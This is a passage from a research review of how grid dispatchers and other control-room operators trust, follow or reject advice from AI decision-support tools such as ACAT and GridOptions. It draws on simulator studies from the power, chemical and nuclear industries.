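Wenskovitch and colleagues present one scenario as the best case for ACAT. Generation is low in part of the southern region, and the loss of a transformer between two substations, KANAWH-1 and CABINC, overloads lines and leaves low voltages at some distant buses. The operator has to change the output of several power stations without overloading other lines.

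Without ACAT, the participant solved the problem in 468 seconds with an action penalty of 368.93. With ACAT, he took 918 seconds and the penalty was 182.30, about half. Both solutions cleared every violation. With ACAT, he ran more checks to confirm the recommendation and rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher. His trust in the tool stayed low. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that ACAT objectively helped him but didn't change his opinion of it.

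If that is right, an expert was slow to accept good advice. Checking it took an extra seven and a half minutes, and the run lasted just over 15 minutes. The manual gave operators 15 minutes to correct the most serious voltage problems. The researchers don't state which deadline applied here, but a dispatcher who takes that long to accept a sound recommendation could run out of time in a worse emergency.

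The comparison can't show that ACAT halved the penalty, because the participant did the unaided run first. By the time he used ACAT, he had solved the problem once and knew which power stations mattered. When he repeated the scenario without ACAT, he finished in 150 seconds with a penalty of 285.30.

The interpretation of this repeat depends on when it took place. If it came before the ACAT run, practice alone had already lowered the penalty by 84 points, and ACAT can account for at most 103 points of the 187-point drop. However, the researchers describe the ACAT run as his second time in the scenario, which would make the repeat his third. In that case, he had already seen the recommendation and the lower-penalty solution, but on his own he went back to a higher-penalty one that took a sixth of the time. An expert might reasonably make that choice during an emergency, since both solutions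 were safe and his was much faster.

### Was it disuse?

Wenskovitch and colleagues describe the participant's behaviour in several scenarios as "disuse", a term for failures caused by people rejecting what automation can do for them. The term implies that he lost something by refusing, but he more likely gained from some of his refusals.

His main complaint was that ACAT too often recommended load shedding, which means cutting off customers. Anderson and colleagues' workflow report lists load shedding as an emergency action, for use only after operators have tried switching equipment and changing generation. The manual in the experiment ruled it out for voltages between 90% and 92% of the normal value, and allowed it below 90% only if the voltage might collapse. ACAT also recommended raising generation too seldom, and it never recommended switching lines or starting idle power stations,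 which are common remedies. An operator who followed its advice could have cut off customers when a nearby generator would have fixed the problem.

Wenskovitch and colleagues report that the participant resolved every scenario without load shedding. This suggests that most of ACAT's proposals to cut load were unnecessary and that he was right to reject them. Some may still have been justified, because the manual allowed load shedding where voltage collapse was possible, as in the western transformer loss, and his own solutions there left some violations in place.

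He found the tool slow for a different reason. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before he could use it. He said that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than solving the problem without it. An operator who ignores a correct recommendation for this reason wastes good advice, but the cause is a labelling decision that a programmer could reverse, and it is little evidence of whether experts resist machines.

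He also told the researchers that he had not seen enough of ACAT to know how reliable it was. This is a reasonable ground for refusing its advice. Suppose a dispatcher would choose the right action in 90% of events, a tool is right in 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 200 events, a dispatcher who always keeps their own answer would avoid 36 of the tool's mistakes and make 16 that the tool would have prevented. If the tool is right in 95% of events, the same dispatcher would avoid only 9 mistakes and make 19 that the tool would have prevented. A dispatcher who has used the tool for two days can't tell which of these situations they are in.

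The two papers don't report which recommendations were correct or which he accepted, changed or rejected, so nobody can calculate an under-reliance rate from them. The evidence that he ignored ACAT is what he said, his trust ratings, and the observation that he performed similarly with and without it.

The last of these, his similar performance, is weak support. In the companion paper, Wenskovitch and colleagues cite it as a sign that he disregarded the recommendations, but they also give that disregard as part of the explanation for it. His performance would look much the same if he had followed advice that was about as good as his own ideas. The clearest case of disregard is the scenario in which he reused a solution he remembered from an earlier run, although ACAT was available. Even there, he may not have rejected any useful advice.

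### How failures could lower trust

After the first scenario, the participant rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures. These ratings fell quickly, and by the third scenario his opinion was beginning to settle. His faith in the tool and attachment to it started very low and rose slightly. The early recommendations may have disappointed him and put him off ACAT for the rest of the experiment, but this is a guess because the papers don't report which recommendations were wrong.

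An experiment with lay participants offers a possible mechanism. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, showed 75 adults (average age 23) a long series of pictures, then asked them 40 times which of two pictures they had seen before. Each time, they answered, received a recommendation from an automated aid, gave a final answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

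Correct recommendations raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong ones lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. One wrong recommendation therefore cancelled out roughly two to four correct ones. Manzey and colleagues had found the same imbalance with one or two failures, and Yang and colleagues showed that it persists when failures are common.

The details suggest that experts might be especially slow to trust a tool. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected someone's wrong answer, but by only 1.2 when it confirmed a right one. Experts are usually right already, so most good advice will only confirm their answers. A wrong recommendation lowered trust by 3.7 points when the person had the right answer and kept it. At these rates, an expert who always kept a right answer would need about three confirmations to make up for one mistake by the tool, and their trust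 would tend to fall if the tool were right less than about three times in four. By the participant's account, ACAT could well have been right less often than that.

This extrapolates from a half-hour picture test to a control room. Yang and colleagues gave feedback after every answer, which dispatchers often don't get, and their participants had no relevant expertise. They measured trust, which can differ from reliance. At least 72 of the 75 participants kept a wrong answer at least once after correct advice, but at least 63 gave up a right answer at least once after wrong advice. These are counts of people, so they don't show which mistake was more common.

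The experiment also didn't compare early failures with late ones. Yang and colleagues describe an older study with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which a pump failed on the 26th and 40th trials. Trust had risen slowly until then and dropped sharply after each fault, so a long good record doesn't prevent the drop. When a tool fails early, users have no such record to consider and may stop consulting the tool before they see it work well. This is plausible and would explain the ACAT participant's behaviour, but confirming it would require an experiment that varied the timing of the failures.

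The previous section described advice to let operators see a tool fail during training so that they don't trust it blindly. But if operators weigh failures several times as heavily as successes, this training could lead them to give up on a tool that is usually right, unless they also see enough successes to judge how often it fails.

### Research since ACAT

PNNL published further ACAT results in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023). The study used the same 118-bus grid to compare operations engineering staff using ACAT, staff working without it, and ACAT alone. In 83% of scenarios, staff using ACAT needed smaller adjustments, such as changes in generation, than ACAT's own solution. In 57% of scenarios, the adjustments staff needed with ACAT were no larger than those they needed without it.

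The first figure suggests that people had good reason to refuse or change ACAT's advice, since their versions were usually less disruptive. The second suggests that having the advice helped little, because 57% includes ties and is not much more than half. Four out of seven scenarios would also give 57%, so these results may overlap with the 2022 runs. Neither percentage measures how often anyone rejected a correct recommendation.

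In the companion paper of 2022, the researchers planned a larger study with several engineers. The project's list of publications ends in 2023, and PNNL's more recent control-room work has moved towards training. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026), a slide presentation given in April by one of the ACAT researchers, describes a course in critical thinking for operators and another in AI literacy. In one proposed exercise, operators study examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly to learn where it tends to fail. This would address the ACAT participant's complaint that he couldn't judge the tool's reliability. The slides list no new trial of ACAT.

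TenneT's GridOptions, described in the first section, is now in use in a control room, though *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* still describes the deployment of AI-based decision support there as in its infancy. Viebahn and colleagues (2025) evaluated the user experience of GridOptions. Such evaluations record what people think of a tool, but operators who like it may still reject some of its best plans. A European project described on CORDIS has built a system that gives operators AI recommendations in simulated grids, railways and air traffic. Its performance measures include robustness, transparency, explainability and usability.

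No published grid study seems to have counted how often operators reject correct machine-learning advice. GridOptions would be a natural place to start, because its operators already choose among real plans. A utility could log each plan they reject and simulate it later to see whether it would have worked better than what they did.

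## The case that the form of the advice decides

Other researchers blame both errors on the form of the advice. Most tools present one answer, which the dispatcher can accept or reject. Dispatchers who trust the tool then follow it even when it is wrong, while those who distrust it ignore good advice. If these researchers are right, designers could reduce both errors by presenting the same calculations differently, and a dispatcher's natural trust or scepticism would matter less.

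### Evidence instead of an answer

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, makes this argument about decision tools in general. A recommendation focuses people on one option, and the usual explanation only gives reasons for it. People inclined to accept the recommendation therefore have no prompt to look further, and those who had another option in mind learn little about it. Miller proposes an alternative he calls evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against whichever option the user wants to examine. It may narrow the field to a few plausible options, but it doesn't have to recommend one.

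In the invented storm, a dispatcher might first ask the tool about the western switch. The tool would show that the switch relieves line B but overloads line C, and the dispatcher could then ask about the northern switch. A conventional tool that wrongly recommended the western switch could have supported that recommendation with a true statement, that the switch relieves line B.

Miller cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. Anderson and colleagues described grid operators as also testing one idea at a time, so a tool that criticises the operator's idea might suit them better than one that supplies a rival idea.

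Some evidence suggests that it also matters whether people see the advice before or after they make a decision. Miller describes experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which some of the general participants had to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation. Measures of this kind slightly reduced over-reliance but made no significant difference to overall performance, and participants liked them least.

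Miller's position paper doesn't test evaluative AI. He concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that his format is unlikely to reduce mental effort. He recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that leave time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation. Planning tomorrow's grid fits Miller's conditions well, but clearing an overload within minutes doesn't.

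Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on a task unrelated to power grids. Participants who saw evidence for and against each possibility made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who received recommendations, but their under-reliance was slightly higher. Since accuracy improved, most of the drop in reliance probably came from cases where the AI was wrong. The result only partly fits the argument, which implies that over-reliance and under-reliance should both fall.

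### TenneT's table of plans

GridOptions, the TenneT tool described earlier, comes closest to evaluative AI in a real grid control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where new solar parks have changed the flow of power. Operators there can reconfigure nine substations, mainly by opening a busbar coupler, a switch that joins two sections of a substation. Each evening, they check whether the grid is likely to stay within its limits the next day.

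The tool first runs a fast, approximate power-flow calculation for each candidate layout at each time step, including cases where a piece of equipment fails. It keeps a selection of layouts that stay within limits for long periods and combines them into strategies, which assign a layout to each time step of the day. A good strategy keeps line loading low, both in normal operation and after a failure, and requires little switching and few open couplers. These aims conflict, so the tool repeats the search many times, weighting them differently each time.

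This produces far more strategies than anyone could read. The program groups them by the substations they use and keeps a few from each group, including the best on each aim, which leaves about 20 to 30. Because of the grouping, an operator who knows that a crew is working in one substation can look for a strategy that avoids that substation, even though the program had no data on the crew. Finally, the tool recalculates the chosen strategies in full, using the same simulation software as the operators.

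Operators see a table with one row per strategy. For each time step, it shows the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above warning thresholds. One row shows the default, with all couplers closed, which operators prefer if it is safe. From the table, they can open detailed results for each contingency or a drawing of the switches. In the first application at TenneT, fairly simple strategies often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10–20%.

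This is much like the table of candidate actions that the dispatcher in the storm had to build by hand. An operator reading it would see the western switch's overload on line C without having to think to check for it. Like the study tool, though, the table can't expose errors in the data, because every row uses the same forecast. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data are usually flawed. If the forecast badly underestimates tomorrow's sunshine, all the rows could be wrong in the same direction.

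Showing several options also has a drawback. Operators need to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before they can use it, and Viebahn, Kop and colleagues worried that a new set every day would overload them. The calculations were also slow. For both reasons, the first deployment used a fixed shortlist, with new results for each day. The developers updated the list less often, for example once a month, after evaluating new strategies with the operators. This review may protect against bad plans at least as well as the table does, since operators can examine each strategy when they are not in a hurry. But a fixed list makes the tool less able to find a new solution for an unusual day.

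The first version also found its strategies through exhaustive calculation and search, without a trained model. Its developers listed machine learning as a possible way to speed it up. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) developed two more methods in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, an exact one that enumerates the possibilities and an evolutionary one that finds good plans by trial and selection. Operators' experience with such tools may not carry over to advice from a neural network, which could be wrong in less predictable ways.

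### The 2025 evaluation of GridOptions

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each session took place in the control room with one operator.

| Measure | Score from 0 to 100 | Grid operators tested |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
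| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |

For the task-success score, the researchers took operators through 11 small tasks and noted whether they completed each one alone, with help or not at all. Four operators needed no help, two asked only about the substation drawings, two needed help more often, and nobody failed a task. The score shows that operators could navigate the tool, but it doesn't measure whether they chose good plans with it. The trust score comes from a questionnaire, in which the operators were moderately positive about AI tools despite having little experience with them.

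The usability and workload scores are much weaker evidence. Only three operators took part in this second round, and the researchers chose two of them because they had done well in the first. They filled in questionnaires after a few broader tasks. A workload score of zero is surprising for a format that Miller expected to demand more thought. Perhaps the tool is very easy to use, but the tasks may also have been easy. The operators sometimes didn't open the substation drawing because they already knew which switches the plan required. They would probably have rated the workload differently on a stressful day with unfamiliar plans.

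Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues state that showing evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, and they describe GridOptions as a form of Miller's evaluative AI. But they acknowledge that their test included no situation in which the AI gave a less than ideal solution, and they suggest testing this in future work. Their claim about reliance is therefore an argument from the tool's design, which their evaluation didn't test. Operators could also over-rely on a table, for example by choosing the row with no red cells without questioning the forecast behind it.

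### Advice that comes with a warning

Another format keeps the single recommendation but alerts the operator when the tool's confidence in it is low. Wickens and colleagues recommended something similar after their experiment on wrong advice. These alerts could save a lot of checking. In the earlier example, checking 100 recommendations to find one error took five hours. If the tool marked five of the 100 as doubtful and the error was among them, checking those five would take 15 minutes.

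A tool can produce too many warnings. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, built a 2021 competition around this problem. Entrants submitted software agents that ran a simulated grid for up to a week in five-minute steps. The grid was a third of the 118-bus model that PNNL used for ACAT, and an opposing program disconnected a line about once a day. The agents could switch lines or change generation. When they were likely to fail, they could also raise an alarm that named one of three areas of the grid. Alarms counted for 30% of the score and the cost of running the grid for 70%.

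To discourage constant alarms, the organisers gave each agent an attention budget, which stood for the time and concentration an operator could spare:

After an alarm: new budget = old budget − 1

With no alarm: new budget = old budget + 1.5 per day, up to a maximum of 3

An agent can raise an alarm only if its budget is at least 1. Suppose it has a full budget of 3 at 8:00 and raises alarms at 8:00, 8:30 and 9:00. The budget recovers by about 0.06 an hour, so after the third alarm it is roughly 0.06, and the agent can't raise another for about 15 hours, until midnight. If the grid is heading for a blackout at 18:00, the agent can't warn anyone. If it had skipped the 8:30 alarm, it would still have had enough budget to give a warning that evening.

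An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a blackout. The ideal was 35 minutes, which would give an operator time to study the problem. An agent earned 100 points for avoiding a blackout and lost 200 if a blackout came without a useful alarm. It earned up to 100 points for a useful alarm, depending on the timing and whether the alarm named the right area.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 scenarios. In the eight that ended in a blackout, the winner gave a useful warning five times and the runner-up four times. Only one of these nine warnings earned the full 100 points. Marot, Donnot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough. The agents are now five years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current software could do.

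No human took part in the test. It represented the operator as a number that fell by 1 with each alarm and recovered at a fixed rate, whether or not the alarm was justified. Real operators would probably react to false alarms. The winning agent raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 across all its scenarios, which included only eight blackouts. Many of these alarms may have been reasonable, because the agent could have been in real difficulty and then recovered. But an operator who interrupted other work for each alarm might well have stopped responding before the useful ones arrived.

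Missing warnings could also be a problem, because an operator who gets used to alarms may take silence to mean that all is well. The winner gave no useful warning of three blackouts.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues also found that it can be harder to warn of a more capable agent's failures. Their simple rule raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. It produced useful alarms in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that took no action, but in only 10 with an expert agent that tried to fix problems, because that agent solved some overloads itself and made the alarms unnecessary. Adding a calculation of the effects of future line outages raised the totals to 21 and 13, respectively. A good recommendation tool could pose the same difficulty, since its remaining mistakes may be the hardest to predict.

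### A suggestion box in a chemical plant

Simulator studies have compared formats with people at the controls, though not on a power grid. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After an hour's training, each participant used one of four set-ups to work through three faults, including a failed pressure controller on a methanol tank.

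| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not ranked | On paper | No |
| 2 | Ranked by importance | On paper | No |
| 3 | Ranked by importance | On screen | No |
| 4 | Ranked by importance | On screen | Yes |

Group 4 saw the AI suggestions in a box next to the procedures. Many participants ignored the box and followed the procedures, and several didn't notice a suggestion straight away. Some used it only when they realised they had no time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both, were confused by apparent contradictions, and gave up on the AI. The suggestions and the procedures largely repeated each other, so these participants seem to have rejected the advice because of how the screen presented it. The ACAT participant's trouble with bus numbers was similar.

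Amazu and colleagues recommend that the tool not show its suggestions immediately, so that operators first use their own judgment and then decide whether to look. This should reduce over-reliance for the same reason that making people decide before they see a recommendation does. But it could increase under-reliance, because operators who are confident in a wrong answer may never look.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support in Control Rooms*, compared on-screen procedures with and without the suggestion box. They report 47 participants, but their group sizes, 23 without the box and 25 with it, add up to 48. The box showed the likely cause of a fault, sometimes before any alarm sounded, and a short version of the procedure. It could also give an exact setting for a control, such as a valve. A trained model produced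 this setting, and the box showed it only if it fell within a range calculated by a second model that experts had helped to build.

On average, participants with the box reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. They also reported a lower workload but were less aware of the situation. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the group without the box scored higher on overall performance. The overall performance result is hard to interpret because Abbas and colleagues describe the measure in one place as based on recovery time and in another as based on how correctly participants stabilised the plant.

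Neither study reports giving anyone a deliberately wrong suggestion. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's settings as optimal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. Larger departures went with slower recovery, which suggests that the settings were generally good, but a participant who rightly overruled a bad setting would still have received a worse score. The studies show that layout affects whether people use correct advice, but they can't show whether the suggestion box would have led people to follow wrong advice. This is worth testing because the group with the box had lower awareness.

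### Explanations and raw data

Designers often try to improve a recommendation by explaining it or showing the data behind it. Researchers call this transparency, and on average it helps. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, summarises a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues covering many kinds of automation. The meta-analysis reports effect sizes, where about 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

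| Effect of more transparency | Routine operation | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −1.02 | −0.44 |

Transparency reduced errors whether the automation worked or failed, but the reduction was less than half as large when it failed. Transparency also increased people's dependence on the automation, and much more so when it failed. These averages come from studies with different tasks and measures, so they don't show that the same people depended more on the automation and made fewer errors. Still, they suggest that transparency is less useful for preventing the errors that most worry grid companies, which are those made when the automation fails.

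Short also describes an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues (2024) in which people managed uncrewed vehicles with advice that was right either 65% or 90% of the time. Making the tool more transparent improved accuracy and led people to reject its advice less often, but only with the less reliable tool. Explanations may therefore help most with less reliable tools, which a grid company would be reluctant to install.

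Explanations can also make people trust a tool too much. In *"Good Enough" Agents*, Rodriguez (2023) ran two experiments on recommender systems, with 526 and 529 participants. He varied the quality of the recommendations, whether the system explained them and how much control people had over it. Both explanations and control could lead to over-trust, but less reliable recommendations reduced it because people went back to using their own judgment. The finding about control is in tension with Miller's expectation that people decide better when they control which options to examine. It doesn't refute him, though, because adjusting a recommender's settings is a different kind of control.

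The drone-alert experiment by Nguyen and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since chat users gave up more correct judgements than dashboard users. Dispatchers could therefore be more likely to follow advice from a more conversational tool, including when the advice is wrong.

Short's own experiments covered both errors that a display of evidence can reveal and errors that it can't. Participants (208 in the first experiment and 163 in the second) decided whether to close a school because of snow, using a forecast that was right 70% or 90% of the time. Some also saw raw data. In the first experiment, forecasts went wrong because weather is hard to predict, so the data agreed with the forecast even when both were misleading. In the second, the forecasting program made calculation mistakes that the data could reveal. Participants trusted the forecasts highly with or without the raw data.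 There were signs that the data helped most when the forecast was less reliable, and that people relied on the better forecast less than they should have.

A dispatcher would face both miscalculations by the model and faulty measurements. A display of line flows could expose a miscalculation, but not a faulty measurement.

Short also points out that the size of an error matters less than whether it changes the decision. The school should close if six inches or more of snow fall. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, the school wrongly stays open. If the forecast is three and five fall, the error is also two inches, but staying open is still the right decision. In the storm example, shifting generation leaves line B at 440 MW, 10 MW below its limit, while the northern switch leaves it at 420 MW. If the forecast for line B is 20 MW too low, only the first plan overloads the line. A dispatcher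 who sees only a recommendation to shift generation can't tell how little room for error it leaves, but two rows showing the line loadings under each plan would make this clear.

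## Do trained operators catch wrong advice?

People who worry about over-reliance expect even experienced dispatchers to follow a wrong recommendation if it looks plausible. Others expect experienced dispatchers to trust their own judgement over the tool, which should lead them to catch most bad advice but also reject some good advice. A trial that gave dispatchers wrong advice would test both expectations directly.

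### The missing trial

A search in October 2026 found no experiment in which researchers gave grid dispatchers deliberately wrong recommendations and counted how many they followed, so there are no rates to report for how often dispatchers follow or reject wrong advice. The search consisted of two queries on arXiv and six on the open web, one of them in Chinese. It didn't cover news archives or PubMed, and it couldn't have found unpublished utility trials. The ACAT papers don't identify which recommendations were wrong, and the GridOptions test included no poor advice.

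A first result could come from AI4REALNET, the European project mentioned earlier that tests AI recommendations in simulated grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE and TenneT. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, the project's evaluation plan has 62 performance measures and 12 scenarios, with protocols for assessing operators' workload, trust and user experience. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* divides the work into two validation campaigns. As of May 2026, the publication list in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* had no results from these human trials. Most of the papers are about algorithms, and the only evaluation of a tool with grid operators is the GridOptions study.

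Results may still appear. *AINETUS*, an early 2026 presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, schedules software integration at RTE for April 2026 and the project's end for March 2027. But measures of trust and workload wouldn't show how often operators follow bad advice. The project uses software that simulates failures and cyberattacks to test the AI's robustness. The experimenters could study how operators respond to wrong advice by using this software to disrupt the AI and then showing operators its flawed recommendations.

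Dispatchers in China already use AI assistants. China Daily (2025) reported that Cai Yunjie, on duty at State Grid's Jiaxing company a few hours after a typhoon made landfall in July 2025, quickly handled a tripping fault with the help of Qihang, the company's "virtual chief dispatcher". This success doesn't show what dispatchers do when the assistant is wrong. Fan, Guo and colleagues, at the China Electric Power Research Institute, describe grid control as a typical case of people and automation working together, but the search found no Chinese experiment that gave dispatchers wrong advice.

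Developers count on dispatchers to catch their tools' mistakes. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* notes that GAIA, a language model that advises dispatchers, leaves final decisions to them. No trial has tested how well dispatchers catch such mistakes, so the best available evidence comes from other trained operators.

### False readings and false recommendations

Some of that evidence comes from experiments that tested operators with false instrument readings rather than bad advice. In the invented storm, line C carried 250 MW before line A failed and 350 MW afterwards. If the tool recommends the western switch, its advice is wrong, because the switch would push line C to 520 MW, above its 500 MW limit. An operator with correct readings can find the overload by running the study tool once.

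Now suppose the meter on line C froze at 250 MW before the storm. The study tool starts from a figure that is 100 MW too low and predicts roughly 420 MW, which looks safe. A dispatcher who checks the recommendation carefully will approve it. They can catch the mistake only by noticing that the reading on line C doesn't fit the others.

Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if contrary evidence was available. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction while the flight instruments visibly disagree may be showing automation bias, but a pilot who has no contrary evidence is not. By this standard, the dispatcher with the frozen meter made an error but was not biased. Testing operators with false readings shows whether they can tell that their evidence is bad, which is a separate question from whether they use good evidence when given false recommendations.

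### One nuclear crew with false readings

In *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant*, Adams, Murchison and Bruneau (2019) ran a pilot experiment to find out what would happen if attackers made a plant's instruments look normal during an accident. The Stuxnet worm had done something similar at an Iranian nuclear facility in 2010. The experiment used one crew of two licensed operators in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. The supervisor chose the procedures and called out instructions, and the other operator checked the plant and carried out the instructions.

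The crew faced two kinds of accident, both of which drained coolant from the reactor. In one, two valves that should have stayed shut let coolant into a system not built for such high pressure. In the other, a relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. The crew went through each accident three times, once with true readings and twice with readings that falsely appeared normal. The researchers mixed in other faults so the operators wouldn't learn what to expect.

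The reactor core had enough cooling in all six runs, and the researchers found no loss of safety. They had also expected false readings to raise the operators' workload and lower their ratings of their own performance, but they found no statistically significant difference in the ratings. Nobody told the operators about the false readings until the end, but in a few scenarios they noticed that something was wrong with the indicators, and once they joked that it could be a cyber-attack.

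Noticing the odd readings may have had little to do with the good outcome. The plant's automatic safety systems also acted during the runs, and the researchers credit the result to the operators and these systems together. The operators said that their job in an emergency is to follow the procedures, and that diagnosis usually waits until the plant is stable. A crew working this way could keep the core cool without ever finding out which reading was false. Procedures cover less of a dispatcher's work, and a power grid may have no automatic system to undo a bad switching action.

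The comparison between true and false readings is also weak. The crew did the runs with true readings first, while they were still having trouble finding the right panels. For one of the two accidents, they rated their workload higher in the run with true readings than in the runs with false ones. After the first day, they stopped trying to diagnose each fault and just followed the procedures. With only one crew, it's impossible to separate the effect of the false readings from the effects of practice and the change of strategy.

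The experiment included no recommendations, so it can't provide an over-reliance rate. Its most useful result for dispatchers is that trained operators noticed readings that didn't fit when the indicators didn't respond as expected to their own control actions. A dispatcher might catch the frozen meter in the same way, because the reading on line C would stay at 250 MW whatever they switched.

### Five nuclear crews and a hidden leak

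A simulator study at Halden in Norway also involved no machine advice, but its crews were more like a dispatcher given a wrong recommendation, because they had a plausible wrong answer and could have found the evidence against it by looking. Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-analysed 2014 recordings of five crews, each with three to five active, licensed nuclear operators, working through two emergencies in which the written procedures were not enough.

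In the steam-generator scenario, the crew feels a blast, supposedly from a nearby construction site. Twelve minutes into the run, a small leak starts in steam generator 2. At 20 minutes, a tube ruptures in steam generator 3, and by 40 minutes the break is complete. The crew has to isolate both generators to avoid releasing radioactive material through their relief valves. But the large rupture hides the small leak, and operators can dismiss radiation readings at generator 2 as "shine", radiation from a bigger leak nearby.

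In the coolant-leak scenario, coolant escapes from two places and spills onto the floor of a neighbouring building. The procedures don't require the crew to find the leaks, although a good crew would look for them. An expert who had worked as an operator and a trainer scored each crew's handling of the main tasks from 1 to 5.

| Crew (licensed nuclear operators) | Steam-generator scenario: average score | Found both damaged generators? | Coolant-leak scenario: average score | Tried to locate the leaks? |
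|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | No | 3.3 | To a limited extent |
| 2 | 3.7 | No | 4.0 | Yes |
| 3 | 3.8 | Yes, after a call from the field | 2.3 | No |
| 4 | 2.7 | No | 2.0 | No |
| 5 | 4.7 | Yes | 2.5 | Yes |

Two of the five crews found that both generators were damaged, but only crew 5 did so without help. Crew 3 found out because the experimenter playing a field operator decided to phone in the result. Crews 1 and 2 suspected generator 2 and sent someone to take samples, but they dropped the idea without following up. In crew 4, two members repeatedly suggested testing generator 2, but their supervisor believed something else and didn't act on the suggestion. Some crews switched from blaming one generator to blaming the other, so they kept assuming that only one was leaking.

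Andersen and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. They think the procedures made it worse. Every crew tried to get samples at first, but only one kept trying after starting the emergency procedures, which didn't call for a diagnosis. In the coolant-leak scenario, crews that went beyond the procedures to look for leaks completed the required steps about as fast as the others, so time alone doesn't explain why some crews didn't look.

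A machine's recommendation could, like these procedures, give operators an acceptable next step and therefore a reason to stop looking. But if the tool had named generator 2, crews 1 and 2 might have followed up on their samples. Experienced operators may therefore be less likely to catch a wrong recommendation when it matches their own first idea, because their experience and the tool's advice then support the same wrong answer.

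The study also gives some evidence that experience can mislead. The crews came from three plants, and the simulator imitated a different one. Andersen and colleagues suggest that crews who didn't search for the coolant leaks may have been following a strategy that would have worked well at their own plants. This problem should matter less for dispatchers, who normally work on a grid they know, though wind and solar power are changing that grid.

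Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are tentative. They searched the recordings for signs of two particular biases, and five crews are too few to test the explanations properly. No untrained people attempted the scenarios, though they would surely have done much worse. The study does show that licensed operators can miss a problem even when they could get the information by phone. It also shows that the same crew's performance can vary widely. Crew 5 did by far the best with the steam generators but scored only 1 out of 5 for cooling the reactor in the other scenario, after it increased its own workload by repeating some procedures while starting others.

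### Does expertise explain the difference?

Experts seem to be better than lay people at catching wrong advice. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments in which people analysed data with help from an AI. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The results show a clear pattern when the studies are grouped by participants and task.

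| Who took part, and in what task | Found automation bias | Found little or none |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, on tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in | 5 | 0 |
| People with training in the field, on a task outside their normal work | 2 | 0 |
| Experts in the field, on a realistic task | 3 (much weaker evidence) | 4 |

The counts are approximate because the first column adds up to ten instead of nine, and the survey's list of nine studies names one of them twice. The pattern would still hold without one or two of the studies, but it doesn't establish that expertise protects people from wrong advice.

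Crowd workers differ from experts in incentives as well as knowledge. They earn more by finishing quickly, and they face no consequences if they wrongly predict whether a stranger will reoffend. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias came from participants who had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. If so, crowd workers might do better when given a good reason to care, and experts who didn't care might do as badly as the crowd workers did.

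The tasks also differ. Most of the studies that found bias asked people to predict something, often from incomplete data, and people rely on AI more when a task is hard. Dispatchers make predictions too, such as when they plan the next day's grid from a forecast that nobody can check until then. But when they clear an overload, they can test a recommendation in the study tool and see the result at once. The survey therefore gives more reason to expect dispatchers to catch wrong advice about the overload than about the plan.

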